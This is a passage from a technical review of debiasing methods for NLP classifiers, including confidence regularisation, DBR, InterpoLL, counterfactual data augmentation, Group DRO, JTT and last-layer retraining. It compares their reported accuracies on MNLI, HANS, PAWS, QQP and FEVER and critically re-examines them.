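| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% | 60.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% | 55.4% |

They write that confidence regularisation finds a "balance point" on PAWS, beyond which accuracy on non-duplicates can't improve without lowering accuracy on duplicates. But the method had already lowered accuracy on duplicates by 5.9 points while raising it on non-duplicates by 10.0, a gain of 1.7 points for each point lost. Switching to product of experts loses another 20.0 points on duplicates and gains another 30.1 on non-duplicates, or 1.5 points for each point lost. The two rates are similar, so these figures don't single out confidence regularisation as the place to stop.

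The better method depends on how much each label matters. If both matter equally, product of experts is better by 5 points. Confidence regularisation has higher overall accuracy only if more than 60% of the pairs are duplicates, and Zhang and colleagues found that 31.3% were in the Quora part of PAWS. A developer who mainly wants to avoid missing duplicates could still prefer confidence regularisation.

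For question pairs, confidence regularisation didn't improve on the trade-off already available from randomly mixing two other classifiers. If a developer used the product-of-experts classifier for a random 23% of pairs and standard BERT for the rest, expected accuracy on PAWS would be 91.0% for duplicates and 18.9% for non-duplicates, almost the same as with confidence regularisation. On QQP, the mixture would score 86.7% and 92.7%, better than the method on both labels.

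The choice of metric can hide these differences. A follow-up by the same team, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), reported F1 scores for each label. On PAWS duplicates, standard BERT scored 48.7, confidence regularisation 49.0 and product of experts 50.3. Product of experts missed many more duplicates but produced far fewer false positives, so its F1 score stayed close to the others. On non-duplicates, the scores were 17.6, 30.9 and 61.2, respectively.

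*Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports one F1 score per method on PAWS: 44.0 for standard BERT, 46.1 for confidence regularisation and 46.7 for the paper's own method. The confidence regularisation figure implies that about 28% of the pairs were duplicates, in which case answering "duplicate" every time would also score 44. The paper's method lost 5.2 points on MNLI, so its small gain on PAWS is weak evidence that it improves the trade-off.

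### When the shortcut solves most of the data

Confidence regularisation lowered accuracy on QQP duplicates by 3.4 points, although it did not lower accuracy on MNLI. Utama and colleagues attribute this to the number of pairs that can be solved from word overlap. Their biased model solved almost 80% of the QQP training pairs, and it gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of all the pairs, compared with 12% on MNLI. With two labels, a teacher that is 95% sure and a $\beta$ of 0.8 produce a target of 64%, and the target moves closer to 50% as $\beta$ rises. More than half of the QQP training pairs therefore have targets that barely favour either answer.

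Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) found evidence for this explanation in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*. They attached a biased model to BERT's third layer, trained the two together, and down-weighted an example for BERT only if the biased model gave the correct label a probability above 80%. They also limited how much the biased model learnt from examples that BERT found hard. Removing that limit raised the share of QQP pairs that the biased model solved confidently from 30% to 44%. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 89.3% on QQP and from 46.5% to 39.7% on PAWS. On FEVER, the share rose from 16% to 28%, and accuracy fell by 3.0 points in distribution and 3.5 points on the symmetric set. Down-weighting more examples coincided with lower accuracy on both kinds of test, but removing the limit also changed which examples were down-weighted.

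If a dataset has too few examples that the shortcut can't solve, adding some should help. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data, an increase of less than 1%, and tested on about 10,000 other PAWS pairs. Standard BERT scored 71.6% overall, and BERT with confidence regularisation scored 77.1%. Without the added pairs, their overall scores were about 37% and 42%, as calculated from the accuracies by label. The added pairs raised both scores by about 35 points, and confidence regularisation added about 5 points with or without them. PAWS no longer tests for distribution shift once the training data includes pairs made in the same way.

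### Divergence-based regularisation

A more recent method keeps the original labels and adds a penalty for relying on a few words. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, call it divergence-based regularisation. They first train BERT in the standard way and find the three words in each pair that contribute most to its prediction. A small network then predicts the label from those words alone. The more uneven its probabilities are, the more likely the method is to mask the words. Finally, a new BERT classifier sees both the original pair and the masked copy, and minimises

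$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\text{JSD}(p, q), \qquad \text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the original pair, $p$ and $q$ are the classifier's probabilities for the original and the masked copy, and $m$ is their average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.5 for MNLI and QQP and 3 for FEVER.

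For example, suppose the classifier gives the three labels probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% on the original but 40%, 35% and 25% after masking. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the penalty is 0.23. The ordinary loss on the pair is only 0.11 if the first label is correct, so training mostly pushes the two predictions to agree.

The table compares DBR with the original version of confidence regularisation. That version's overall QQP and PAWS accuracies come from Ghaddar and colleagues.

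| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, v1 | Symmetric, v2 | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as listed for DBR | 84.5% | 62.4% | 85.6% | 55.1% | 63.1% | 91.0% | 33.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.3% | 69.1% | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% | 89.1% | 40.0% |
| DBR | 84.5% | 68.6% | 86.4% | 59.2% | 66.4% | 90.7% | 41.8% |

DBR is better on QQP, where it loses 0.3 points rather than 1.9. Elsewhere the two methods perform about equally. Li and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs, and the 1.8-point difference on PAWS would be about one standard error on the 677-pair development set.

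DBR looks stronger than confidence regularisation in the DBR paper's own comparison because the scores for confidence regularisation, 83.9% on MNLI and 67.7% on HANS, come from the 2020 follow-up. The biased model there was a copy of BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples, with no information about which shortcut to look for. DBR doesn't need to know the shortcut either, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But DBR only roughly matches the earlier 2020 result, and its advance is doing so without hand-built features.

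The size of DBR's gain is also uncertain. Li and colleagues probably copied their standard BERT results from Ghaddar and colleagues, since all six figures that both papers report are identical. The two teams used different learning rates and batch sizes, and the HANS scores of standard models vary by several points between set-ups.

It is also doubtful that the masked words are shortcuts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that influential words can carry the meaning, like "excellent" in a film review, so they mask words only some of the time. Their small network reached 97% accuracy on MNLI training pairs using three words from each pair, far above BERT's accuracy on new pairs with the full text. This is probably because BERT had already trained on those pairs, and it both chose the words and supplied their representations. The network's confidence may therefore be a poor measure of how well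 a shortcut alone predicts a pair's label.

### Other claims of no cost

Several other methods aim to keep in-distribution accuracy, with mixed results. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) trains a model's internal representation to contain less shortcut information. Li and colleagues list it at 84.2% on MNLI and 68.3% on HANS, close to the scores for confidence regularisation. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (2023) is more similar to confidence regularisation in method, since it also softens the labels of easy examples. They list it at 81.2% on MNLI, a loss of more than three points, and 68.1% on HANS. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains on HANS and PAWS while maintaining in-distribution accuracy, but for larger language models than BERT.

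The largest gains come from Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*. Their method, InterpoLL, uses a small BERT model to divide the training data into examples it gets right and examples it gets wrong. Whenever the main classifier trains on an easy example $x_i$, the method mixes in the representation of a randomly chosen hard example $x_j$ with the same label:

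$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 0.5)$$

Here $f$ is BERT's internal representation. The easy example keeps its label and most of its content, but its shortcut becomes a less reliable signal.

Korakakis and colleagues also ran earlier methods on BERT-base, five times each. Two of these methods, Group DRO and DFR, need data divided into groups. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, and DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced groups. The first four rows below are from other studies. "Annealed" versions come from the 2020 follow-up and gradually restore the influence of easy examples during training.

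| Training | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Ghaddar and colleagues) | 84.5% | 62.4% | 91.0% | 33.5% |
| Ghaddar and colleagues' method | 83.2% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 46.5% |
| Confidence regularisation, unknown shortcut, annealed | 84.3% | 67.1% | 89.0% | 43.0% |
| Reweighting, unknown shortcut, annealed | 82.3% | 69.7% | 85.2% | 57.4% |
| Standard (Korakakis and colleagues) | 84.9% | 62.4% | 90.2% | 33.8% |
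| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7% | 71.9% | 89.8% | 52.7% |
| JTT | 84.1% | 71.8% | 89.3% | 52.5% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 89.5% | 52.9% |
| DFR | 84.4% | 72.3% | 89.4% | 53.5% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 89.8% | 56.9% |

InterpoLL gained 13 points on HANS and 23 on PAWS, but lost 0.3 points on MNLI, 0.6 on FEVER and 0.4 on QQP. Each loss is about the size of the variation between runs, but accuracy fell on all three datasets. On a dataset of abusive tweets, average accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.8%. Korakakis and colleagues say the method does not compromise accuracy on the easy majority of examples, though they also acknowledge that it can lower in-distribution accuracy.

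Their runs also test confidence regularisation independently. It again lost almost no accuracy on MNLI, but it lost 1.3 points on FEVER, where Utama and colleagues had found a gain of 0.6. On PAWS it scored 52.7%, compared with the earlier 40.0%. The starting point does not easily explain this difference, because standard BERT scores on PAWS are similar across studies, including 32.2% in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019). JTT's results differ even more, with 71.8% on HANS here and about 58% in both 2026 studies described earlier. The set-up seems to favour debiasing methods in general, so InterpoLL's lead over the other methods in the study is more informative than its absolute scores.

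The data used for tuning also matters. The 2020 follow-up chose its settings from training data alone. Ghaddar and colleagues tuned theirs on the challenge sets, which they acknowledge is not ideal, though they used the same settings for all three tasks. Korakakis and colleagues compared four distributions for $\lambda$ by accuracy on MNLI and HANS, and the one they use did best. If that comparison guided their choice, their HANS result is somewhat optimistic.

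## Training on counterfactual examples

Down-weighting and soft targets only work if the training data contains examples where the shortcut fails. In SNLI, a cue like "nobody is" always appears with the contradiction label, so the developer has to add examples where it doesn't, usually by editing existing ones so that the cue stays and the label changes.

Suppose the training data contains 100 reviews of horror films, 80 negative and 20 positive. A classifier that uses the word "horror" to predict a negative review labels 80 of them correctly. An editor then rewrites each review to reverse its sentiment without changing the genre, which produces 80 positive and 20 negative copies. In the combined 200 reviews, "horror" appears equally often with each label, so its weight in the log-odds model drops from 1.39 to zero. Words of praise and complaint keep their weight because the editor changed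 them along with the label.

Training on the copies alone would not have this effect, because "horror" goes with praise in 80% of them and the classifier would learn the shortcut in reverse.

### Original and revised text

Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers on the original reviews, the revised reviews or both, and tested each one separately on original and revised reviews. The table gives the results for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that here uses only word frequencies.

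| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

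Training on revised reviews alone lowered the SVM's accuracy on original reviews by almost 22 points and BERT's by 7. Reversed cues like "horror" probably explain part of this drop, and the editors' own habits may explain another part. When trained and tested on the same type of review, with equal amounts of training data, the SVM scored 91.2% on revised reviews but only 80.0% on originals, so the revised reviews must contain plainer signals. When editors made a review positive, the words they added most often included "great", "best" and "amazing". BERT could also distinguish revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

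Kaushik and colleagues tested how well the unedited text alone predicts sentiment by deleting the edited passages from the original training reviews. The remaining text was compatible with either sentiment. Three of the five models trained on it, including the SVM, still classified 58% to 60% of the test reviews correctly, while BERT did no better than chance.

With equal amounts of training data, mixing in revised reviews lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points for the SVM and 1.7 for BERT, but raised it by 1.1 to 3.7 points for the other three models. BERT's loss amounts to about eight of the 488 test reviews, so it could easily be due to chance. Adding 1,700 revised reviews to the first 1,700 originals still raised BERT's accuracy on original reviews by 1.1 points, though adding 1,700 more originals raised it by 2.8. Adding the revised reviews to 19,000 originals did not change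 BERT's accuracy on original reviews and raised its accuracy on revised ones by 5.6 points.

The SVM benefited less from revised reviews when they were a small part of the training data. It scored 87.3% on revised reviews after training on equal numbers of original and revised reviews, but 76.2% when originals outnumbered revisions by eleven to one. This is because, by the arithmetic of the horror example, a cue that is right in 80% of 19,000 originals is still right 75% of the time after a developer adds 1,700 revised copies that reverse the correlation.

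On SNLI, the workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis, and the choice turned out to matter. All rows are for BERT.

| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 3,300 with revised premise | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 3,300 with revised hypothesis | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| 6,600 revised, both kinds | 64.7% | 64.6% | 67.8% |
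| 8,300, originals and both kinds | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Training on the mixture instead of 8,300 original pairs lowered accuracy on original pairs by 4.3 points. It raised accuracy by 20.0 points on pairs with a revised premise, but by only 3.5 points on pairs with a revised hypothesis.

When a worker edits the premise, the hypothesis keeps its cue words but the label changes, so the cue predicts the wrong label. When a worker rewrites the hypothesis, new cue words can enter along with the new label. This seems to have happened often. The words workers most often added to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction include "no" and "inside", and those they added for the opposite change include "outside" and "people". A network trained only on SNLI's original hypotheses, without premises, scored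 15.4% on pairs with a revised premise but 53.2% on pairs with a revised hypothesis. Always giving the most common label would score 34.6%. Training on revised hypotheses therefore partly reinforces the old shortcuts, and editing the premise is a better way to weaken a cue in the hypothesis.

### Comparisons with ordinary data

Accuracy on revised text is a narrow test, because the training data includes text that the same workers revised in the same way. Kaushik and colleagues also tested sentiment models on Amazon reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews, comparing training on the mixture with training on an equal number of original IMDb reviews. The mixture gave better results in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test set. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp.

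The same data was less useful for inference. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 mixed SNLI pairs, on random SNLI samples of the same size, and on only the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had edited. They ran each set-up 20 times with different settings and tested on MNLI. The mixed data did no better than the random samples, but better than the 1,700 originals alone. In an earlier study of reading comprehension, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal similarly found that counterfactual data did no better than ordinary data of the same size and cost.

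The tie on MNLI is weak evidence that the counterfactuals left the shortcuts intact, because MNLI shares many of SNLI's cues. The "false is not true" stress test for negation provides stronger evidence against the counterfactuals, since RoBERTa did worse on it after training on the mixed data than after training on either ordinary sample. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Kaushik's workers often added "no", which is consistent with that explanation. On HANS, accuracy stayed below 3% with every training set, so the comparison can't show whether the edits affect reliance on word overlap.

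Edited copies also repeat most of the original's wording. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 different four-word sequences in the mixed data and 60,200 in an equally large sample of SNLI. They argued that there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data if editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one. Kaushik's workers took about four minutes to revise each sentence. Language models have since made edits cheap, which weakens the argument about cost but not the argument about variety.

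A clearer trade-off appeared in three tasks from social media research. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021), Sen, Samory and colleagues replaced half of the original training examples with label-changing counterfactuals, keeping the total size the same. For sexism they replaced only a quarter, because the available edits only changed sexist examples to non-sexist ones. The table gives BERT's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

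| Task | Same source, originals only | Same source, with counterfactuals | Other source, originals only | Other source, with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

When trained with counterfactuals, BERT lost 0.03 to 0.05 in distribution and gained 0.02 to 0.10 on out-of-distribution data. The in-distribution loss again includes the effect of having fewer original examples. On hate speech, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score of BERT trained with counterfactuals by 0.08, compared with 0.02 for BERT trained without counterfactuals. On the other two tasks, synonyms lowered the score slightly less for BERT trained with counterfactuals.

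Sen and colleagues found that edits directly changing what the classifier is meant to detect worked better than general ones such as adding a negation, especially for sexism. In one direct edit, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". About 79% of the sexism edits changed a gender word. When an edit removes the gender word along with the sexism, a classifier could learn to treat the word itself as sexist. An average F1 score can't rule this out. The relevant test is accuracy on harmless comments that mention women, scored separately, as CivilComments allows for several groups.

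### Core features that editors leave alone

An editor needs to change only enough of a text to change its label. Other features that bear on the label stay the same, so they appear with both labels, just as shortcuts do. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls the result myopia, because the classifier learns to use only the kinds of features that editors changed. Joshi and He (2022) had similarly blamed the limited benefits of counterfactual data on a lack of variety in the edits.

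Fan and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with three groups of features: core features that editors change, core features that they leave alone, and shortcuts. The sizes of the weights that each group receives from ordinary data are $|\Phi_e|$, $|\Phi_u|$ and $|\Phi_r|$. An ideal classifier would use both groups of core features and no shortcuts. Training on original data keeps all three groups, while training on originals and edited copies keeps only the edited features. The cosine similarity to the ideal classifier, where 1 means the same direction, is then

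$$\cos\theta_{\text{orig}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{|\Phi_r|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2+|\Phi_u|^2}}}, \qquad \cos\theta_{\text{edited}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{|\Phi_u|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2}}}$$

If all three sizes are equal, the similarity is 0.82 with original data and 0.71 with edited copies, so the edits make the classifier worse. If the unedited core features are half as large as the others, the similarities are 0.75 and 0.89, so the edits help. Fan and colleagues argue that simple tasks such as sentiment analysis have few core features, so edits change most of them, while natural language inference has many. This would explain why the same kind of data helped on Amazon reviews but not on MNLI, although MNLI's familiar shortcuts could also be the reason.

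The analysis is too pessimistic because it assumes that editors always change the same features. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, and on average both workers edited only about a quarter of the positions that either one edited. Most core features will therefore change in some copies, but their weights will still fall. Suppose a core feature agrees with the label in 90% of the originals, and editors update it in a quarter of the copies. Over originals and copies together, it agrees with the label only 60% of the time, and its log-odds weight falls from 2.20 to 0.41. If editors update it in half of the copies, the weight is 0.85. A classifier that gives core features too little weight loses accuracy on every test set, including the original one.

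Fan and colleagues add two penalties during training to recover the neglected features. One favours features that predict the label in both the original and the edited data, and the other constrains how the classifier represents the shortcut features across each pair. They report gains of 1.0% to 5.9% on data from other sources.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

Automatic editing began with simple methods, such as the word substitutions that Wang and Culotta chose by statistical matching in 2021. Language models can now rewrite whole sentences and check one another's output, which makes it practical to edit tens of thousands of examples.

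Román Jaimes selected 14,631 SNLI training pairs whose hypotheses contain phrases closely tied to one label. GPT-5 mini edited each premise to change the label but left the hypothesis unchanged, so each phrase appeared with conflicting labels. Jaimes then took an ELECTRA-Small classifier that had undergone standard training on SNLI and trained it further at one-fiftieth of the original learning rate. One version was trained only on the selected pairs and their edited copies. Another was also trained on an equal number of random SNLI pairs, redrawn for each of the three passes through the data.

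| Training | SNLI accuracy | Contrast set accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then originals and edited copies | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then the same, mixed with random SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs reduced the drop in SNLI accuracy from 5.3 points to 1.0 without lowering consistency, the share of pairs in which the model classified both members correctly. As the number of edited pairs grew, SNLI accuracy fell steadily without mixing but stayed near 88.4% with it. Consistency levelled off at about 81% in both cases.

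Román Jaimes attributes the 5.3-point loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learnt earlier when it trains on new data. Two features of the edited data suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the loss. As in the contrast set, only a sixth of the pairs were neutral, and a classifier that learns this proportion will predict "neutral" too rarely on SNLI. The models that checked the edits also had instructions to treat the premise as a complete description of the scene. Under that rule, a hypothesis about a dog that the premise doesn't mention is a contradiction, whereas SNLI's workers would often have written such a sentence as a neutral example. Adding random SNLI pairs to the training data corrects both problems, whether or not the network had forgotten anything. Accuracy for each label would help to separate the explanations.

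The 17.5-point gain in consistency also calls for caution, because some of it may come from learning how these particular edits work. The same language models produced the contrast set and the training data, following the same instructions. The contrast set targets the ten phrases most strongly tied to each label, and the training data targets the top twenty. Accuracy on SNLI premises revised by people would be a more independent test. A larger model than ELECTRA-Small might also start with higher consistency and gain less.

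Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) used human revisions as a test in *COBA*. Their method breaks a text into short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, and several trained classifiers vote on which words matter. A language model then changes the statements containing words that most of the classifiers rely on, keeps those containing words that only some rely on, and rebuilds a text with a different label. The new text doesn't have to stay close to the original, so this method produces more variety than minimal edits. Its weakness is the vote, because classifiers trained on the same data tend to learn the same shortcuts. If most of them rely on "nobody", the method treats that word as essential to the label and changes it, which leaves the shortcut in place.

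The reported results show no trade-off. With BERT, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 95.4% on IMDb, from 86.2% to 90.1% on SNLI and from 82.4% to 91.1% on MNLI. On human-revised text, it rose from 52.3% to 87.2% for IMDb and from 70.2% to 75.8% for SNLI.

These gains are hard to reconcile with other studies. BERT-base usually scores about 84% to 85% on MNLI, and none of the debiasing methods described so far raised that by more than a few tenths of a point. The IMDb baseline of 52.3% on revised reviews is even stranger, because it is close to guessing, whereas Kaushik's BERT scored 82.2% after training on 1,700 original reviews and 88.3% after 19,000. Compared with 88.3%, a score of 87.2% would be no improvement. Changing labels also may not have caused the gains on other data. In a test on short film reviews from another dataset, the area under the ROC curve (where guessing gives 50%) rose from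 63.2% to 83.2% with Jin and colleagues' method and to 83.0% with AugGPT, which rewrites examples without targeting shortcuts.

### Rewrites that keep the label

A developer can also change the cue and keep the label, rather than the reverse. Alavi used the language model Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite 50,000 MNLI training pairs under the same twelve instructions as in the flip-rate test. Two attempts for each pair and instruction produced about 1.3 million rewrites before checking. Alavi then trained BERT on accepted rewrites of all twelve kinds. One version also penalized BERT for giving different answers to an original and its rewrite.

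| Training | Steps | MNLI matched | HANS | HANS non-entailment | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 84.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% | 10.9% |
| Rewrites, with penalty | 4,000 | 84.6% | 59.4% | 20.1% | 8.8% |
| Rewrites, with penalty | 12,000 | 84.5% | 63.3% | 28.5% | 8.6% |
| Rewrites, no penalty | 12,000 | 84.5% | 64.7% | 31.7% | 8.8% |

The best version raised HANS accuracy by 5.7 points and lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.1. Accuracy on the entailment half of HANS, calculated from the other figures, was 97.7%, compared with 98.0% for standard training. The HANS gain therefore did not come simply from BERT predicting "non-entailment" more often. In the same study, product of experts with overlap features gained almost twice as much on HANS but lost more on MNLI.

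It is less clear that the rewrites caused the gain on HANS. The flip rate (how often a rewrite changes the answer) had already fallen to 8.8% after 4,000 steps, when HANS accuracy had barely moved. Another 8,000 steps raised HANS accuracy by 3.9 points but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Few of the rewrites resembled the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails. Longer training alone could have raised HANS accuracy, and Alavi doesn't report results for a standard classifier trained for the same extra steps.

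Choosing the kinds of edit automatically did not help. At 12,000 steps, three methods that chose them by their effect on BERT or by BERT's mistakes reached 62.3% to 62.8% on HANS, slightly below the accuracy from using all twelve kinds. The method based on mistakes had a language model compare pairs that BERT got wrong or found difficult with pairs that it got right confidently, and propose how they differed. The proposals that passed the later tests were mostly about style, such as sentence complexity, and none concerned word overlap or negation.

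The statistics did pick up negation. In one run, "no" occurred in 46% of the hypotheses that BERT confidently and correctly labelled as contradictions and in 4% of the difficult ones. But the language model mostly turned this evidence into descriptions of style, and the few surviving proposals about negation failed later checks. Word overlap never came up because it is a relation between two sentences, and the statistics counted words in one sentence at a time. A developer who already suspects overlap would do better to write an instruction for it and check that the rewrites include pairs where overlap misleads.

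### When the checker accepts a wrong edit

A person or an automatic checker has to verify the label of every edited example. Kaushik and colleagues rejected about 2% of the revised reviews and discarded about 9% of the natural language inference data. Automatic checkers accept some edits with the wrong label, and training on these reduces the weight the classifier gives to core features.

Alavi works out how many wrong edits the log-odds model can tolerate. If the core feature is right with probability $p$ and a share $\delta$ of accepted edits has the wrong label, the core is effectively right with probability $p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\delta$. It still outweighs the remaining shortcuts as long as

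$$\delta < \delta^* = \frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}$$

where $R$ is the total log-odds weight of the shortcuts that the edits don't cover. Suppose the core is right 90% of the time and one uncovered shortcut is right 80% of the time. Then $\sigma(R)$ is 0.8 and the limit is 12.5%. Above that, the shortcut wins whenever it conflicts with the core. If the edits cover every shortcut, the limit rises to 50%. If the uncovered shortcut is right 95% of the time, it outweighs the core even with perfect checking.

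The limit can disappear when the core feature and an uncovered shortcut both always predict the correct label in the original data. A wrong edit then contradicts the core feature but agrees with the shortcut, so the classifier can fit it only by relying more on the shortcut. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, a single wrong edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Stronger regularisation, which keeps the weights small, prevented this because the classifier no longer had to fit every example.

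Wrong edits also lowered the accuracy of real networks in Alavi's experiments. In the bird pictures with two shortcuts, Alavi deliberately added wrong edits by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the label. When the other edits covered only the background, adding 5% wrong edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When they covered both the background and the watermark, the same share lowered it only from 98.2% to 96.8%. At 10%, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty for inconsistent answers and 96.9% without it. The penalty makes wrong edits more harmful because it directly trains the network to give both birds the same answer.

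There was no such experiment on text, but the checks on the MNLI rewrites suggest which edits are most likely to produce wrong labels. A second NLI classifier disagreed with the accepted labels most often for rewrites that lengthened the hypothesis (6.6 points more) or added a negation (6.2 points more). Lengthening the hypothesis is risky because the premise may not support the added details. The selection method that searched for prediction-changing edits chose both kinds, starting with longer hypotheses in every run. An edit that really changes the label also tends to change the prediction, so this kind of search favours rewrites that the checker wrongly accepted. Wrong labels may therefore have contributed to the early fall in HANS accuracy that Alavi attributes to one shortcut replacing another.

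Alavi recommends auditing a sample of each kind of accepted edit and dropping the kinds with too many errors. In the bird experiment, skipping this audit lowered worst-group accuracy from 98.2% to 85.6%. However, a small audit catches only gross failures. If a developer checks 50 edits and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. An error rate of 5% was enough to lower accuracy by 30 points when the edits covered only one of the two shortcuts.

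## Group reweighting, last-layer retraining and feature erasure

A developer who knows which training examples contain a shortcut can debias a classifier without writing new text. The usual method is to divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, and give more weight to the groups where the shortcut points to the wrong label. MNLI is usually divided into six groups, one for each combination of label and the presence or absence of a negation word. CivilComments has sixteen groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

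Some groups are too small to affect average accuracy much. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on 206,175 MNLI pairs, of which only 1,521 were entailments with a negation word.

### Group DRO and Just Train Twice

Sagawa and colleagues' method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

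$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. After drawing an example from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, it multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the classifier with a step proportional to $q_g$. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until the classifier fits them better. The method needs a group label for every training example.

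Group DRO has little effect on a classifier that can fit all its training data, because every group's training loss then approaches zero. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT to that point, worst-group accuracy on MNLI was 66.4% with Group DRO and 65.7% with standard training. When they stopped training early, Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than standard training (77.7% versus 66.0%) but lower average accuracy (81.4% versus 82.8%).

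Giving every group the same fixed weight on MNLI multiplied the smallest group's influence by about 23, but worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below that of standard training. A group's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. In a later experiment in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), standard BERT was right on 80.4% of entailments with negation but only 67.9% of neutral pairs with negation. Equal weighting gives these two groups the same weight, whereas Group DRO shifts weight towards the harder one.

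Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids labelling the training data by group. The developer trains a first classifier for a limited number of steps and collects the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong. A second classifier then minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

with $\lambda$ above one. JTT still needs group labels on a validation set to choose $\lambda$ and the length of the first training run. On pictures of birds, choosing the settings by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5%.

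The first classifier's errors only roughly identify the groups. On CivilComments, the worst group made up 0.9% of the training data and 7.8% of the error set. On MNLI, its share rose only from 1.0% to 2.2%, so nearly all the extra weight went to other pairs. This may explain why JTT loses more average accuracy on MNLI, and why on HANS it mostly reduced errors on one label while increasing them on the other.

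### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts from a classifier with standard training and changes only its last layer. If $h(x)$ is the representation that the rest of the network, the encoder, produces for text $x$, the last layer computes the label scores as

$$z(x) = V h(x) + c$$

In deep feature reweighting (DFR), the developer freezes the encoder, discards the last-layer parameters $V$ and $c$, and fits new ones on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, kept all of the smallest group and drew random samples of the same size from the others. They repeated this ten times and averaged the weights. DFR needs group labels only for the retraining data. This should be held-out data, because they found that reusing training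 data worked significantly worse.

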